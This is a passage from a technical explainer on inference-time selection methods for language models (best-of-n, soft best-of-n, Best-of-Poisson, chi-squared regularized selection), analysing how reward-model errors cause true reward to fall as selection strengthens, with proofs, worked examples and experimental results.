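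Sriraman and Block also prove that if no single response has positive probability under the reference model, every selection rule has a case where its win-rate regret is at least a constant times the smallest value of M d + E(M). Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor, so no other rule can do much better in the worst case. It also uses close to the fewest possible samples. If only a tenth of responses are good, as in the example, any rule needs at least 38 draws to guarantee a win-rate regret of 0.01, even with a perfect reward model.

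A large n is still harmful because the n d term keeps growing. The paper's variant of best-of-n, which chooses at random from the top fraction of samples, avoids this.

### Why rare, large errors matter less for win rate

The win rate depends only on how a response ranks. Suppose the best 1% of responses have a true reward of about 1, and all others have at most 0.01. Suppose also that the reward model ranks everything correctly except that it places the second-best 1% above the best 1%.

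Only pairs with one response from each of these two groups are in the wrong order, so the pairwise error is 0.0002. With 500 samples, best-of-n almost always returns a response from the second-best group. That response beats at least 98% of the reference model's responses, so the loss in win rate is at most 2 percentage points. But the true reward is about 0.02, compared with 1 for a policy that always chooses from the best group. Even the best n, 69, gives an average true reward of only about 0.26.

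The squared error reveals this defect much better. Swapping the two groups' proxy rewards gives a mean squared error of about 0.02. The coverage coefficient is 100, so √(C ε²) is about 1.4, which is more than the whole range of rewards. The theory of Huang and colleagues therefore correctly gives no guarantee in this case.

The constructions behind their lower bounds also depend on rare responses that change the average reward a lot but the win rate only a little, which is why, according to Sriraman and Block, those bounds don't carry over. They also show that if true rewards have no upper limit, regret in average reward can be arbitrarily large even as the pairwise error and the excess mass approach zero.

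Rare errors can still lower the win rate if the affected responses are truly bad. In the running example, the top-scoring 5% of responses are worthless and lose almost every comparison, so the win rate peaks at n = 4, as the average reward does.

### What the two results assume

As Sriraman and Block acknowledge, the two theorems are consistent because they start from different assumptions. For right-or-wrong tasks they largely agree, since regret in win rate is exactly half of regret in average reward.

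Neither error measure is stricter in all cases. Sriraman and Block prove that the pairwise error can be zero while the squared error is huge, as happens when the proxy reward is a large multiple of the true reward. The squared error can also be tiny while the pairwise error is substantial, if many responses have nearly the same quality and small errors change their order.

Their main objection to the squared error is that it depends on the scale of the scores, which has no effect on best-of-n. A reward model that gives every right answer 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.1 ranks them perfectly but has ε = 0.1. With C = 10, the cube-root rate is then a useless 0.61. This is simple to fix, because the bound of Huang and colleagues also holds when the error is measured after any increasing transformation of the scores, and here such a transformation can reduce the error to zero.

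The pairwise error has a similar weakness on right-or-wrong tasks. Two right answers tie in true reward but usually have different scores, and each such pair adds to the error. If half of the answers are right, even a perfect ranking has a pairwise error of 0.25. Rounding the scores to two levels before measuring the error fixes this problem. The response with the highest score also has the highest rounded score, so the proof still applies.

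The right measure of success depends on the task. Win rate suits a chat assistant that people judge by preference, but it treats a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one alike if both lose the same comparisons. When some failures are much more serious than others, average reward is the better measure, and the result that best-of-n is nearly optimal no longer applies.

The result also weakens when the opponent is a different model, as in benchmarks that compare every response with one from GPT-4. Sriraman and Block's bound then multiplies the n d term by L, the largest probability ratio between the opponent and the reference model. When discussing the comparison policy, they consider a uniform limit on such ratios unrealistic for long responses, and the same objection applies to L.

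### Choosing n from the guarantees

To use either guarantee, a practitioner must know how the comparison policy's probabilities relate to the reference model's and how large the reward model's error is. The comparison policy is usually hypothetical, and measuring the error requires true rewards. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know the n at which the true reward starts to fall, especially for an individual prompt.

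Even with these quantities known, the formulas can give a bad n. In the running example, if the proxy reward is the quantile itself, ε is 0.22. If the comparison policy draws evenly from responses between the 90th and 95th percentiles, C is 20 and the cube-root formula gives n ≈ 27, far above the best n of 4. The true reward at n = 27 is 0.23, about half that of a single random response. A less selective comparison policy, drawing evenly from the 45th to the 95th percentile, has C = 2 and gives n ≈ 6, with a true reward of 0.60. The formula doesn't specify which comparison policy to use.

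The win-rate bound is too loose to be useful in the running example. The pairwise error d is about 0.10, so the n d term alone reaches 0.5 at n = 5. Even with the best choice of n, M and comparison policy, the bound guarantees a win rate of only about 20%, while a random response wins 50% of the time and best-of-4 wins 66%. The bound is useful only when n d is small, which for n = 64 requires a pairwise error well below 1%.

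The coverage terms are easier to use than the error terms. On a right-or-wrong task, C is the inverse of the pass rate, which we can estimate from a modest number of labelled answers. If 2% of answers are right, a sample of 50 contains at least one right answer 64% of the time, and a sample of 230 does 99% of the time. We can therefore work out from the pass rate how many draws a good reward model could use. Whether the actual reward model can handle that many depends on its errors among the highest-scoring responses, and anyone with enough labels to measure those errors can estimate V(n) directly.

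## Soft best-of-n: drawing a response with a probability that rises with its score

In best-of-n, n sets both how many responses there are to choose from and how strongly selection favours the highest scores. Soft best-of-n separates the two. It draws n responses and picks one at random, with a probability that rises with its score. A second parameter, the inverse temperature λ, sets how steeply that probability rises.

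### The algorithm and its limits

Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, define the rule in three steps:

1. Draw n responses independently from the reference model.
2. Score every response with the reward model.
3. Return response i with probability exp(λ × score of i), divided by the sum of the same expression over all n responses.

We converted the original formulas, which use the temperature 1/λ, to use λ. With λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely, so the result is the same as a single draw from the reference model. As λ goes to infinity, the rule becomes best-of-n.

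The next table applies the rule to Lambert's four responses, which have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. Their true rewards, 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, are invented for this example.

| λ | Chance of each draw, 1 to 4 | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 12%, 22%, 40%, 27% | 0.610 | 0.507 |
| 5 | 3%, 14%, 61%, 22% | 0.696 | 0.483 |
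| 20 | 0%, 0.2%, 98%, 2% | 0.796 | 0.404 |
| infinity | 0%, 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.800 | 0.400 |

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) give a reason for the exponential form in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*. Among all ways of choosing from the n candidates, this form maximizes the average score plus 1/λ times the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread across the candidates.

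Unlike best-of-n, this rule depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ that works for one reward model may not work for another. Replacing each score with its proxy quantile avoids this problem, and the calculations below use quantiles, except those labelled as using raw scores.

### Why selection stops sharpening as n grows

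A candidate's chance of selection is its own weight, exp(λ × score), divided by the total weight of the pool. In a large pool, the total is close to n times the average weight under the reference model. The distribution of returned responses therefore approaches

probability under the reference model × exp(λ × score) / average of exp(λ × score)

The exponentially tilted reference distribution has the highest average score of any distribution with the same KL divergence from the reference model. Its advantage over best-of-n can be large. In an example by Verdun and colleagues, three responses have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.42 and an average score of 0.24, while the tilted distribution with the same divergence averages 0.32.

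With quantiles as scores and λ = 5, the tilted distribution makes the top responses about 5 times as likely as the reference model does. Its average quantile is 0.807 and its KL divergence is 0.65, both almost the same as for best-of-4. Drawing a thousand candidates instead of a hundred hardly changes these figures.

The effect on true reward is clear in the running example, where the top-scoring 5% of responses are worthless.

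| n | Soft best-of-n, λ = 5 | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 4 | 0.595 | 0.619 |
| 8 | 0.604 | 0.560 |
| 16 | 0.600 | 0.394 |
| 64 | 0.592 | 0.035 |
| unlimited | 0.589 | 0 |

Soft selection still has a peak, at around n = 8, but the true reward falls by only 0.015 after it.

### How fast it converges

Verdun and colleagues' proofs imply that soft best-of-n returns each response with at least n/(n + M) times its probability under the tilted distribution, where M + 1 is the largest factor by which tilting raises any response's probability. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average score is therefore also at least n/(n + M) times the average under the tilted distribution. For quantile scores and λ = 5, M is 4.03, so the average score is at least about 80% of the tilted average with 16 samples and 94% with 64.

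They also bound the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the distribution of soft best-of-n:

divergence ≤ log(1 + v/n)

where v is the variance of the weights divided by the square of their average. For any scores between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n. If nothing else is known about the scores, about 370 samples are needed to guarantee a divergence of 0.1 at λ = 5. For quantile scores, v is only 1.53, and 15 samples are enough.

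The paper also claims that the distance between the two distributions cannot shrink faster than 1/√n. This contradicts the n/(n + M) result, which implies that the total variation distance (the largest difference in probability for any set of responses) is at most M/(n + M).

These results concern the score used for selection, so they apply equally to good and bad reward models. If the reward model is bad, the tilted distribution may be worse than the reference model.

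They also require the average weight to be finite. When raw scores have heavy-tailed errors, such as Student t errors, the average of exp(λ × score) is infinite. The highest score in a large pool is then usually so far above the second highest that soft selection almost always picks that response, as best-of-n would. Soft selection on unbounded raw scores therefore gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors, which can make V(n) fall. Quantile scores restore the limit because they cannot exceed 1.

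### The condition for the best λ

Take one pool of n candidates with quantiles u₁ to uₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of returning candidate i. Raising λ slightly changes pᵢ at the rate

pᵢ × (uᵢ − ū)

where ū is the average quantile under the current probabilities. Candidates above this average become more likely and those below it less likely. If we multiply by each candidate's true reward rᵢ and add up, the pool's expected true reward changes at the rate

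Σ pᵢ rᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

which is the covariance of true reward and proxy quantile within the pool. A user cannot know in advance which pool will be drawn, so the best λ depends on the average over pools. At a peak between zero and infinity, this average covariance is zero.

Khalaf and colleagues derive this condition in their appendix, but their main text omits the averaging and sets the covariance over all returned responses to zero. That covariance also includes differences between pools, so the two conditions are not equivalent. With n = 1, for example, λ has no effect and the covariance within each pool is zero, yet the overall covariance in the running example is 0.060. The difference between the conditions disappears as n grows, because large pools are all alike.

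At λ = 0, the average covariance is (n − 1)/n times the covariance of true reward and quantile under the reference model. A small λ therefore helps whenever true reward and quantile are positively correlated. On a question with right and wrong answers, a second sample helps in best-of-n under the same condition, so softening the choice does not make a reward model useful if it ranks the wrong answer above the right one in most pairs.

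For an unlimited pool in the running example, the average true reward is

[e^(0.95λ) × (0.95 − 1/λ) + 1/λ] / (e^λ − 1)

This value is highest, at 0.590, when λ ≈ 4.6. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n does slightly better (0.619 at n = 4), but any λ from 2.5 to 7 gives at least 0.56 with no limit on the number of samples. The value still falls sharply when λ is far too large, to 0.516 at λ = 10 and 0.331 at λ = 20.

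We can also tune the number of candidates and λ together. Five candidates with λ = 15 give 0.625, a little more than best-of-4. The gain comes from pools in which a defective response only just outscores a good one, because soft selection often returns the good one. Soft selection also loses little when two good responses have similar scores.

To find λ from labelled data, Khalaf and colleagues simulate many pools, average their covariances and search for the λ at which the average is zero. They acknowledge that their claim of a single peak does not cover soft best-of-n, and that standard estimates of soft best-of-n's density made the search numerically unstable. A simpler method is to compute the average true reward for several values of λ on the same simulated pools and choose the λ with the highest average.

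### What the bounds imply for weak reward models

Aminian and colleagues study how the quality of the reward model affects soft best-of-n. For scores between 0 and 1, they prove that

KL divergence from the reference model ≤ log(n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−λ)))

The bound is zero at λ = 0 and approaches λ as n grows, so the divergence stays limited however many samples one draws. The bound is often loose. With λ = 5 and 64 samples, it is 3.8, which is higher than best-of-64's divergence of 3.17, but the actual divergence for quantile scores is at most about 0.65.

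Their regret bound compares soft best-of-n with a policy that always returns the truly best response:

regret ≤ √ε(λ) × (√C₁ + √C₂) + √(2 log(1 + (C₁ − 1)/n)) + (log C₂)/λ

C₁ is one divided by the probability that the reference model produces the response with the highest proxy reward, and C₂ is the same for the highest true reward. The second term is the loss from drawing too few samples, and the third is the loss from choosing softly. The first depends on the "tilted error" ε(λ), defined as

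ε(λ) = (1/λ) × log of the average of exp(λ × error²)

which is close to the mean squared error for small λ and rises to the largest squared error as λ goes to infinity.

Suppose one response in a thousand has an error of 1 and the others have none. Then ε(λ) is 0.002 at λ = 1, 0.03 at λ = 5 and 0.65 at λ = 20. For best-of-n it is 1, the same as if every response had an error of 1. A moderate λ is therefore better when the reward model is weak and makes rare but serious errors. If the reward model is perfect, the first term is zero and the bound is lowest for best-of-n.

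The theorem assumes that Aminian and colleagues' "calibrated" true and proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference model, and that the best response has a reward of exactly 1. These assumptions conflict because, if rewards were spread perfectly evenly, every response would have probability zero, and C₁ and C₂ would be infinite.

The bound also guarantees nothing in the paper's numerical example, where C₁ and C₂ are 20, n is 256 and the reward model is wrong about 5% of responses. Regret cannot exceed 1, and the bound's lowest value is 5.2, at λ = 1.9. The bound for best-of-n is higher, at 9.3, but this does not prove that soft selection has lower regret, because both figures are only upper bounds.

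Their experiments are more direct evidence. OLMo-2 1B, a small language model, wrote up to 256 responses to prompts from AttaQ, a set of safety-test questions, and GPT-4o rated how harmless the selected responses were. With Beaver 7B, a weak reward model, the ratings for best-of-n fell at large n, and soft selection with a suitable λ reduced the fall. The effect was small, with plotted scores between about 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings may also be unreliable, because the printed instructions to GPT-4o define the grades 0, 1 and 2 but then list 1, 2 and 3 as the possible answers.

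### A test in robot control

Khattar and colleagues tested soft selection on a simulated robot arm in November 2026. The robot's model proposes n short sequences of movements. A verifier simulates the next five control steps of each sequence and scores it for safety and progress, and the robot carries out the selected sequence before planning again. The researchers introduced three kinds of error into the verifier's simulation: random errors in object positions, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each coordinate; an arm that responded too weakly to commands; and an arm that responded too strongly. The simulated world in which the robot acted had none of these errors. They ran 60 cases ten times each.

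With an accurate verifier, raising n from 1 to 75 increased the share of runs completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut safety violations from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the flawed verifiers, safe completion rose only to 47.0% on average, and violations fell only to 9.1%. In some groups of tasks, safe completion clearly fell. In the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, it dropped from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75 when the verifier's simulation made the arm too responsive. The researchers picked these groups after seeing the results.

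Records of individual decisions in 40 of the cases show a cause. When object positions contained errors, the selection rule chose the candidate with the most progress among those the verifier predicted to be safe. The chosen action was in fact unsafe in 95 decisions at n = 5 and 161 at n = 75. A stricter safety filter based on the same predictions would not have caught these actions.

They then kept n at 75 and tried soft selection with λ = 0.5, 2, 8 and 16. The table shows safe completion, with violations in brackets, for the settings they highlight.

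| Error in the verifier | Best-of-75 | Soft selection | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions | 44.5% (9.8%) | 45.8% (8.2%) | 2 |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% (7.8%) | 53.0% (5.2%) | 16 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% (9.5%) | 52.2% (7.2%) | 8 |

For the two arm errors, λ = 0.5 lost most of the gain over a single sample. No λ was best in every case, and Khattar and colleagues describe the improvement as modest. The improvement is also uncertain, because each completion rate has a standard error of about 2 points and choosing the best of four settings on the same runs makes soft selection look somewhat better than it is.

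Soft selection with a flawed simulation completed more runs safely than best-of-75 with an accurate one. If this is more than chance, it is probably because even the accurate verifier checks only five steps ahead in runs of up to 200, so its score is still a proxy.

The researchers divided the scores by their typical spread within a pool to make λ comparable. This spread was more than four times as large with position errors as with either arm error. For the raw scores, the settings in the table correspond to λ values of about 18, 650 and 350.

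### Adding random noise to the scores

Soft best-of-n can also be run as ordinary best-of-n on noisy scores. This version adds an independent random number to each score, drawn from a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/λ and cumulative distribution function exp(−exp(−λx)), and returns the response with the highest total. The selection probabilities are exactly those of soft best-of-n. Other kinds of noise also make the choice random, but with different probabilities.

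Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, use this equivalence to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. If one person's data can change any score by at most Δ, then with noise of scale 2Δ/ε, including that person's data changes the probability of returning any given response by at most a factor of e^ε. With Δ = 0.1 and ε = 1, the noise scale is 0.2, which gives soft best-of-n with λ = 5.

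They also study how far the reward model overestimates the returned response. If its errors are normally distributed, the average overestimate approaches

λ × variance of the errors

as n grows, whereas for best-of-n it increases without limit. With a standard deviation of 0.35 and λ = 5, the limit is 0.61. If all responses were equally good, best-of-16 would already have an overestimate of 0.62, and best-of-1,000 would have 1.13.

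However, a bounded overestimate does not imply a better response. When errors are normal and independent of true quality, V(n) never falls, so soft selection reduces the overestimate but also lowers the true reward.

Jain and colleagues also prove a regret bound under normal errors. Apart from a term that shrinks with n, and up to constant factors, it is

regret ≤ C/λ + λε² + √(C ε²)

where C is the coverage coefficient and ε² is now the reward model's mean squared error. The bound is lowest at λ = √C/ε, where it matches the best rate that any rule can guarantee, up to a constant. But the theorem requires n to grow exponentially with λ, and its formula for λ can fail badly when errors are not normal.

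The earlier example with three responses shows the problem. There, C = 10, ε = 0.01, and one response in 10,000 was worthless but had the highest score. The formula gives λ = 316. With an unlimited pool, soft selection on the raw scores then returns the worthless response almost every time, for a regret of 0.9. With λ = 10, the regret is 0.003, compared with 0.007 for best-of-n at its best n. Soft selection works well at λ = 10 because a good response scores almost as high as the worthless one and is a thousand times as common.

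In the experiments, Phi-3-Mini answered questions from three benchmarks, with n = 4,096 and four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single response, first for best-of-n and then with noise added.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasst, 1.4B | −5.2, 0.3 | 2.5, 2.3 | −5.2, 1.3 |
| Gemma, 2B | −1.9, 1.2 | 5.5, 4.2 | 2.1, 2.9 |
| Llama, 3B | 7.6, 6.9 | −12.7, 1.9 | 10.8, 9.1 |
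| Armo, 7B | 6.5, 5.8 | 8.4, 3.4 | 6.1, 4.5 |

In the four cases where best-of-n did worse than a single response, adding noise to the selection removed the loss but gave at most a small gain over a single response. Noise also helped slightly in a fifth case. In the other seven it reduced accuracy, usually by less than two points but by five with Armo on MMLU. The Llama reward model gave the largest gain from best-of-n on MATH and the largest loss on MMLU, so the amount of noise needs to be set for each task as well as for each reward model. Best-of-n used 4,096 samples in these comparisons, so they don't show whether noisy selection would beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

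## Best-of-Poisson: drawing the sample count at random

Soft best-of-n needs two parameters, and it approaches the exponentially tilted distribution only when the pool is large. Khalaf and colleagues proposed Best-of-Poisson, which is ordinary best-of-n with n drawn at random, to get close to the same distribution with one parameter and few samples.

### The algorithm and its distribution

The rule has one parameter, the Poisson rate μ:

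1. Draw a whole number k from the Poisson distribution with mean μ, which gives k the probability e^(−μ) μᵏ/k!.
2. Run best-of-n with n = k + 1.

Adding 1 guarantees at least one response and makes the average number of samples μ + 1. With μ = 3, the rule draws one response 5% of the time, two 15%, three 22%, four 22%, five 17%, and six or more 18%.

To find the distribution of the selected quantile, consider the one guaranteed draw and the k extra draws separately. The winner is below u if the guaranteed draw is below u, which has probability u, and all the extra draws are too, which has probability uᵏ. Averaging uᵏ over the Poisson distribution gives e^(−μ(1−u)). Therefore

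probability that the selected quantile is below u = u e^(−μ(1−u))

and differentiating gives

density at u = (1 + μu) e^(−μ(1−u))

The density at the very top is μ + 1, the average number of samples, just as it is n for best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues also derive the average quantile and the KL divergence from the reference model:

average quantile = 1 − 1/μ + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ²

KL divergence = log(μ + 1) − 1 + e^(−μ−1) (Ei(μ + 1) − Ei(1))/μ

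Here Ei is the exponential integral, a standard function in numerical software. One line of the paper's proof has a wrong antiderivative, but the final formula is correct. The table compares best-of-Poisson at two values of μ with best-of-n at the same average number of samples.

| Rule | Average quantile | KL divergence | Chance that u is below 0.50 | Chance that u is above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
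| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 3 | 0.772 | 0.495 | 11% | 4% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.800 | 0.636 | 6% | 4% |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 63 | 0.984 | 3.159 | under 0.1% | 47% |
| Best-of-64 | 0.985 | 3.175 | under 0.1% | 47% |

At μ = 3, the random count hardly changes how often the rule returns a response from the top 1%, but it nearly doubles how often it returns one from the bottom half. Most of those bottom-half responses come from runs with only one or two draws. At μ = 63, random and fixed counts give almost identical results.

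### How close it comes to the optimal trade-off

Khalaf and colleagues compare Best-of-Poisson with the tilted distribution, which has the smallest possible KL divergence for its average proxy reward. They assume proxy rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For each μ, they choose the inverse temperature λ so that both distributions have the same average proxy reward, then subtract the tilted distribution's KL divergence from Best-of-Poisson's.

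They prove an exact formula for this gap. The gap cannot be negative, because the tilted distribution is optimal. They find the upper limit numerically, by solving for λ and evaluating the formula over the range of μ, and report that the gap is at most about 0.007. But their formula gives a maximum of about 0.0007, near μ = 3.5, so the reported limit is about ten times larger than necessary.

Ordinary best-of-n is already close to optimal by this measure, with a gap of about 0.02 for n between 2 and 4. At the KL divergence of best-of-4, the tilted distribution would raise the average quantile only from 0.800 to 0.804, so Best-of-Poisson could improve on best-of-n only slightly.

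When the averages match, the gap also equals the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson from the tilted distribution. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.0007 means that the two distributions' probabilities for any set of responses differ by less than 0.02, so their average true rewards differ by less than 2% of the reward range. In the running example, where the top-scoring 5% of responses are worthless, Best-of-Poisson with μ = 3.5 has an average true reward of 0.596, and the matching tilted distribution, with λ ≈ 4.6, has 0.590.

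The assumption of evenly spread proxy rewards is essential, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* also notes, because Best-of-Poisson uses only the order of the rewards, while tilting also depends on their size. The assumption holds if the proxy reward is defined as the quantile, but it generally fails for raw scores. In the earlier three-response example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, Best-of-Poisson has an average score of about 0.25 at the same KL divergence as best-of-4, compared with 0.24 for best-of-4 and 0.32 for the tilted distribution.

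The result also concerns only the trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence. A rule can be nearly optimal in that respect and still have a worse trade-off between true reward and KL divergence. The running example shows this clearly:

| Rule | KL divergence | Average proxy quantile | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3 | 0.432 | 0.750 | 0.611 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 3.5 | 0.587 | 0.793 | 0.596 |
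| Best-of-4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.619 |

Best-of-3 stays closer to the reference model than Best-of-Poisson and has a higher true reward.

### Why a random count cannot beat the best fixed n

Best-of-Poisson chooses its count before it draws any responses. Once the count is n, it is the same as best-of-n and has an expected true reward of V(n). Its overall expected true reward is therefore a weighted average:

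e^(−μ) × [V(1) + μ V(2) + (μ²/2) V(3) + (μ³/6) V(4) + …]

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so if some fixed n maximizes V(n), no value of μ can do better. For any μ above zero, Best-of-Poisson does strictly worse unless V(n) is the same for every n, because the Poisson distribution gives every count some probability. If V(n) keeps rising and has no maximum, then for any given μ, some fixed n still does better.

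In the running example, Best-of-Poisson reaches at most 0.596, at μ ≈ 3.5, compared with 0.619 for best-of-4. The loss is smaller when V(n) is flatter around its peak. In Khalaf and colleagues' smooth example, where the best fixed n is 12 or 13, Best-of-Poisson with μ = 12 loses less than 2% of the maximum.

The proof does not use the Poisson formula, so it applies to any random count that is independent of the responses. It also holds for an average over prompts if all prompts share the same μ. It does not apply to rules that use the scores to determine whether to draw again. One such rule, stopping at the first response above a well-chosen threshold, gave 0.69 in the running example, well above the result for the best fixed n.

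### Finding the best μ

The best μ balances the gains and losses from a slightly higher rate. Khalaf and colleagues' condition is that the average of

true reward × (u − 1 + u/(μu + 1))

over the responses that Best-of-Poisson returns is zero. Multiplying by the density gives an equivalent form in terms of the quantile reward curve:

∫₀¹ Q(u) (μu² + (2 − μ)u − 1) e^(−μ(1−u)) du = 0

The bracket is negative for low quantiles and positive for high ones. At μ = 3.5, it changes sign at the 79th percentile, so raising μ slightly makes responses below that percentile less likely and those above it more likely. HedgeTune uses labelled responses to solve this equation, as it does when choosing n, but μ needs no rounding because it can be any positive number.

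When μ rises slightly, the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the average of V(n + 1) − V(n) over the current random count n. At the peak this average is zero, so the gains from one more sample at some counts cancel the losses at others. At μ = 0 the rate is V(2) − V(1), so a small positive μ helps exactly when a second sample does.

This also shows which curves are safe to search. If we insert the earlier formula for the value of one more sample, the rate of change becomes

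∫₀¹ u(1 − u) e^(−μ(1−u)) dQ(u)

The changes in Q do not depend on μ, so the valid form of the variation-diminishing argument for best-of-n also applies here. As μ varies, the true reward has no more turning points than Q does, and if Q has a single peak, the true reward has at most one.

Khalaf and colleagues' stronger claim, that there is at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, is also false for Best-of-Poisson. In the earlier counterexample, the true reward rises from 0.40 at μ = 0 to 0.56 at μ ≈ 2.6, falls to 0.055 at μ ≈ 45 and has risen to 0.63 by μ = 1,000, so a search for a zero derivative could again end at the minimum.

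A safer method is to compute the exact curve V̂(n) from the labelled pool and average it with Poisson weights for several values of μ, as long as counts above the pool size are very unlikely. But the same curve also gives the best fixed n, which will look at least as good on the same data, so tuning μ is worthwhile only if there is another reason to use a random count.

### What a random count offers

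One such reason is finer control over the KL divergence. Khalaf and colleagues point out in their slides that best-of-n can adjust it only in coarse steps. It is 0.193 for n = 2 and 0.432 for n = 3, with no value in between, whereas Best-of-Poisson with μ = 2 gives 0.299. This matters mainly for small n, because the steps become relatively finer as n grows.

We can also fill the gap with a coin flip, drawing two or three responses with equal probability. This gives a KL divergence of 0.293. In the running example, the true reward is 0.591, compared with 0.579 for Best-of-Poisson with μ = 2. The coin flip does better because it avoids very small and very large counts. Its average proxy quantile is slightly lower, 0.708 instead of 0.716, so its higher true reward does not contradict the near-optimality result.

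The strongest reason is probably the link to the tilted distribution. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly trains a model to maximize average proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, and the tilted distribution is the exact solution to that problem. Sampling from it directly is impractical, because choosing each next token would require a sum over every possible continuation. Training has to be repeated for each penalty strength, whereas with Best-of-Poisson a developer can compare strengths by changing μ, without any training. For large μ, the matching λ is close to μ + 1. The comparison is reliable only if the training would also use quantiles as its reward, for the reason given above.

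Best-of-Poisson also uses close to the minimum number of samples needed to approximate the tilted distribution. A rule that draws m responses on average and returns one of them cannot make any response more than m times as likely as it is under the reference model. The tilted distribution with λ ≈ 4.6 makes the top responses 4.7 times as likely, so producing it exactly would take at least 4.7 draws on average. Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.0007 of this distribution with 4.5 draws on average.

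### Variable computation per prompt

The number of samples varies from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of √μ. At μ = 3, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.7. About 3% of prompts get eight or more samples. At μ = 63, the average is 64 and the count is usually between 48 and 80, so it varies much less relative to the average.

The total number of samples over many prompts is easy to predict. A thousand prompts with μ = 3 take 4,000 samples on average, with a standard deviation of about 55. The number for a single prompt is less predictable, which could be a problem for a service that promises a maximum response time or has a fixed number of parallel calls. Capping the count would solve this, though it would slightly change the distribution. All the calls for a prompt can still run in parallel, because the count is known before sampling starts.

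Best-of-Poisson draws the sample count independently of the prompt and the scores, so unlike adaptive methods such as *AdaBoN*, it does not direct extra samples to the prompts that need them most. There is also a probability of e^(−μ), or 5% at μ = 3, that a user receives a response without any selection. This is a drawback if the reward model is meant to screen out harmful responses.

### When μ is too high

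Randomizing the count does not prevent reward hacking. As μ grows, small counts become very rare, and the true reward approaches the value of Q at the top of the ranking, as it does for best-of-n. The table gives the true reward in the running example.

| μ | Average number of samples | Best-of-Poisson | Best-of-n with the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.538 | 0.572 |
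| 3 | 4 | 0.594 | 0.619 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.555 | 0.560 |
| 13 | 14 | 0.436 | 0.432 |
| 49 | 50 | 0.076 | 0.072 |

Best-of-Poisson responds more smoothly to μ than best-of-n does to n, because it averages V(n) over neighbouring counts. This average is below V(n) near the peak, where the curve bends downwards, and slightly above it far beyond the peak, where the fall is levelling off. A random count therefore reduces the loss from choosing far too many samples, but only by about 0.004 in the last two rows. It doesn't reduce the loss from moderate errors. Values of μ from 2 to 6 give a true reward between 0.572 and 0.596, while fixed counts from 3 to 7 give between 0.580 and 0.619.

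Khalaf and colleagues saw the same kind of fall in their experiment with corrupted summary scores. Best-of-Poisson has no separate parameter like soft best-of-n's λ to limit selection, and raising μ has almost the same effect as raising λ. In the running example, best-of-Poisson with μ = 19 has a true reward of 0.331, the same as soft selection from an unlimited pool with λ = 20.

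## Chi-squared regularized selection

The weights in soft best-of-n grow exponentially with the score, so a rare response with a very high raw score can receive most of the weight. Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, a rule whose weights grow only linearly. The name refers to the reinforcement learning principle of using cautious estimates where data are scarce. The rule has two parameters, the number of samples n and the regularization strength β. Once n is large enough for a given β, drawing more samples does not weaken the rule's guarantee.

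### How the chi-squared divergence limits the damage

For each response, let w be its probability under a selection rule divided by its probability under the reference model. The chi-squared divergence is

chi-squared divergence = ½ × average of (w − 1)²

where the average is over the reference model's responses. (Some papers leave out the ½.) Since w averages 1, the divergence also equals ½(W − 1), where W is the average of w². W is 1 for a single random response and n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2, for best-of-n.

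W matters because of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average scoring error of the returned response is the average of w × error over the reference model's responses. Therefore

average error of the returned response ≤ √(W × ε²)

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses. Keeping W small thus limits how far the true reward can fall short of the score, whichever responses the errors affect.

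Suppose one response in 10,000 has an error of 1 and the others have none, so that ε² is 0.0001. A selection rule that returns this response 10% of the time has an average error of 0.1. Its W is 100.8, so the inequality limits the average error to 0.1004, just above the actual value. The rule's KL divergence is only 0.60, less than that of best-of-4. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of w, so a thousandfold increase in the probability of one rare response adds little to it.

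### The target distribution

The rule aims for the distribution that maximizes

average score − β × chi-squared divergence

Raising w slightly for one response gains its score, at a cost that grows in proportion to β × w. At the maximum, score − βw must be the same number for every response that the rule can return, because otherwise moving some probability from one response to another would improve the result. We call this number the threshold τ. Solving for w gives

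w = max(0, score − τ)/β

A response's target probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by this w. Responses that score below τ have target probability zero. The target probabilities must add up to 1, which determines τ.

A small β gives a high threshold and strong selection, while a very large β gives almost the reference model's own distribution. If scores lie between 0 and R, no response becomes more than 1 + R/β times as likely as it was under the reference model. Because β has the same units as the score, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

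### The algorithm

We cannot sample from the target distribution directly, because τ depends on all possible responses. The algorithm estimates τ from one batch of responses and selects from another:

1. Draw n responses from the reference model and score them.
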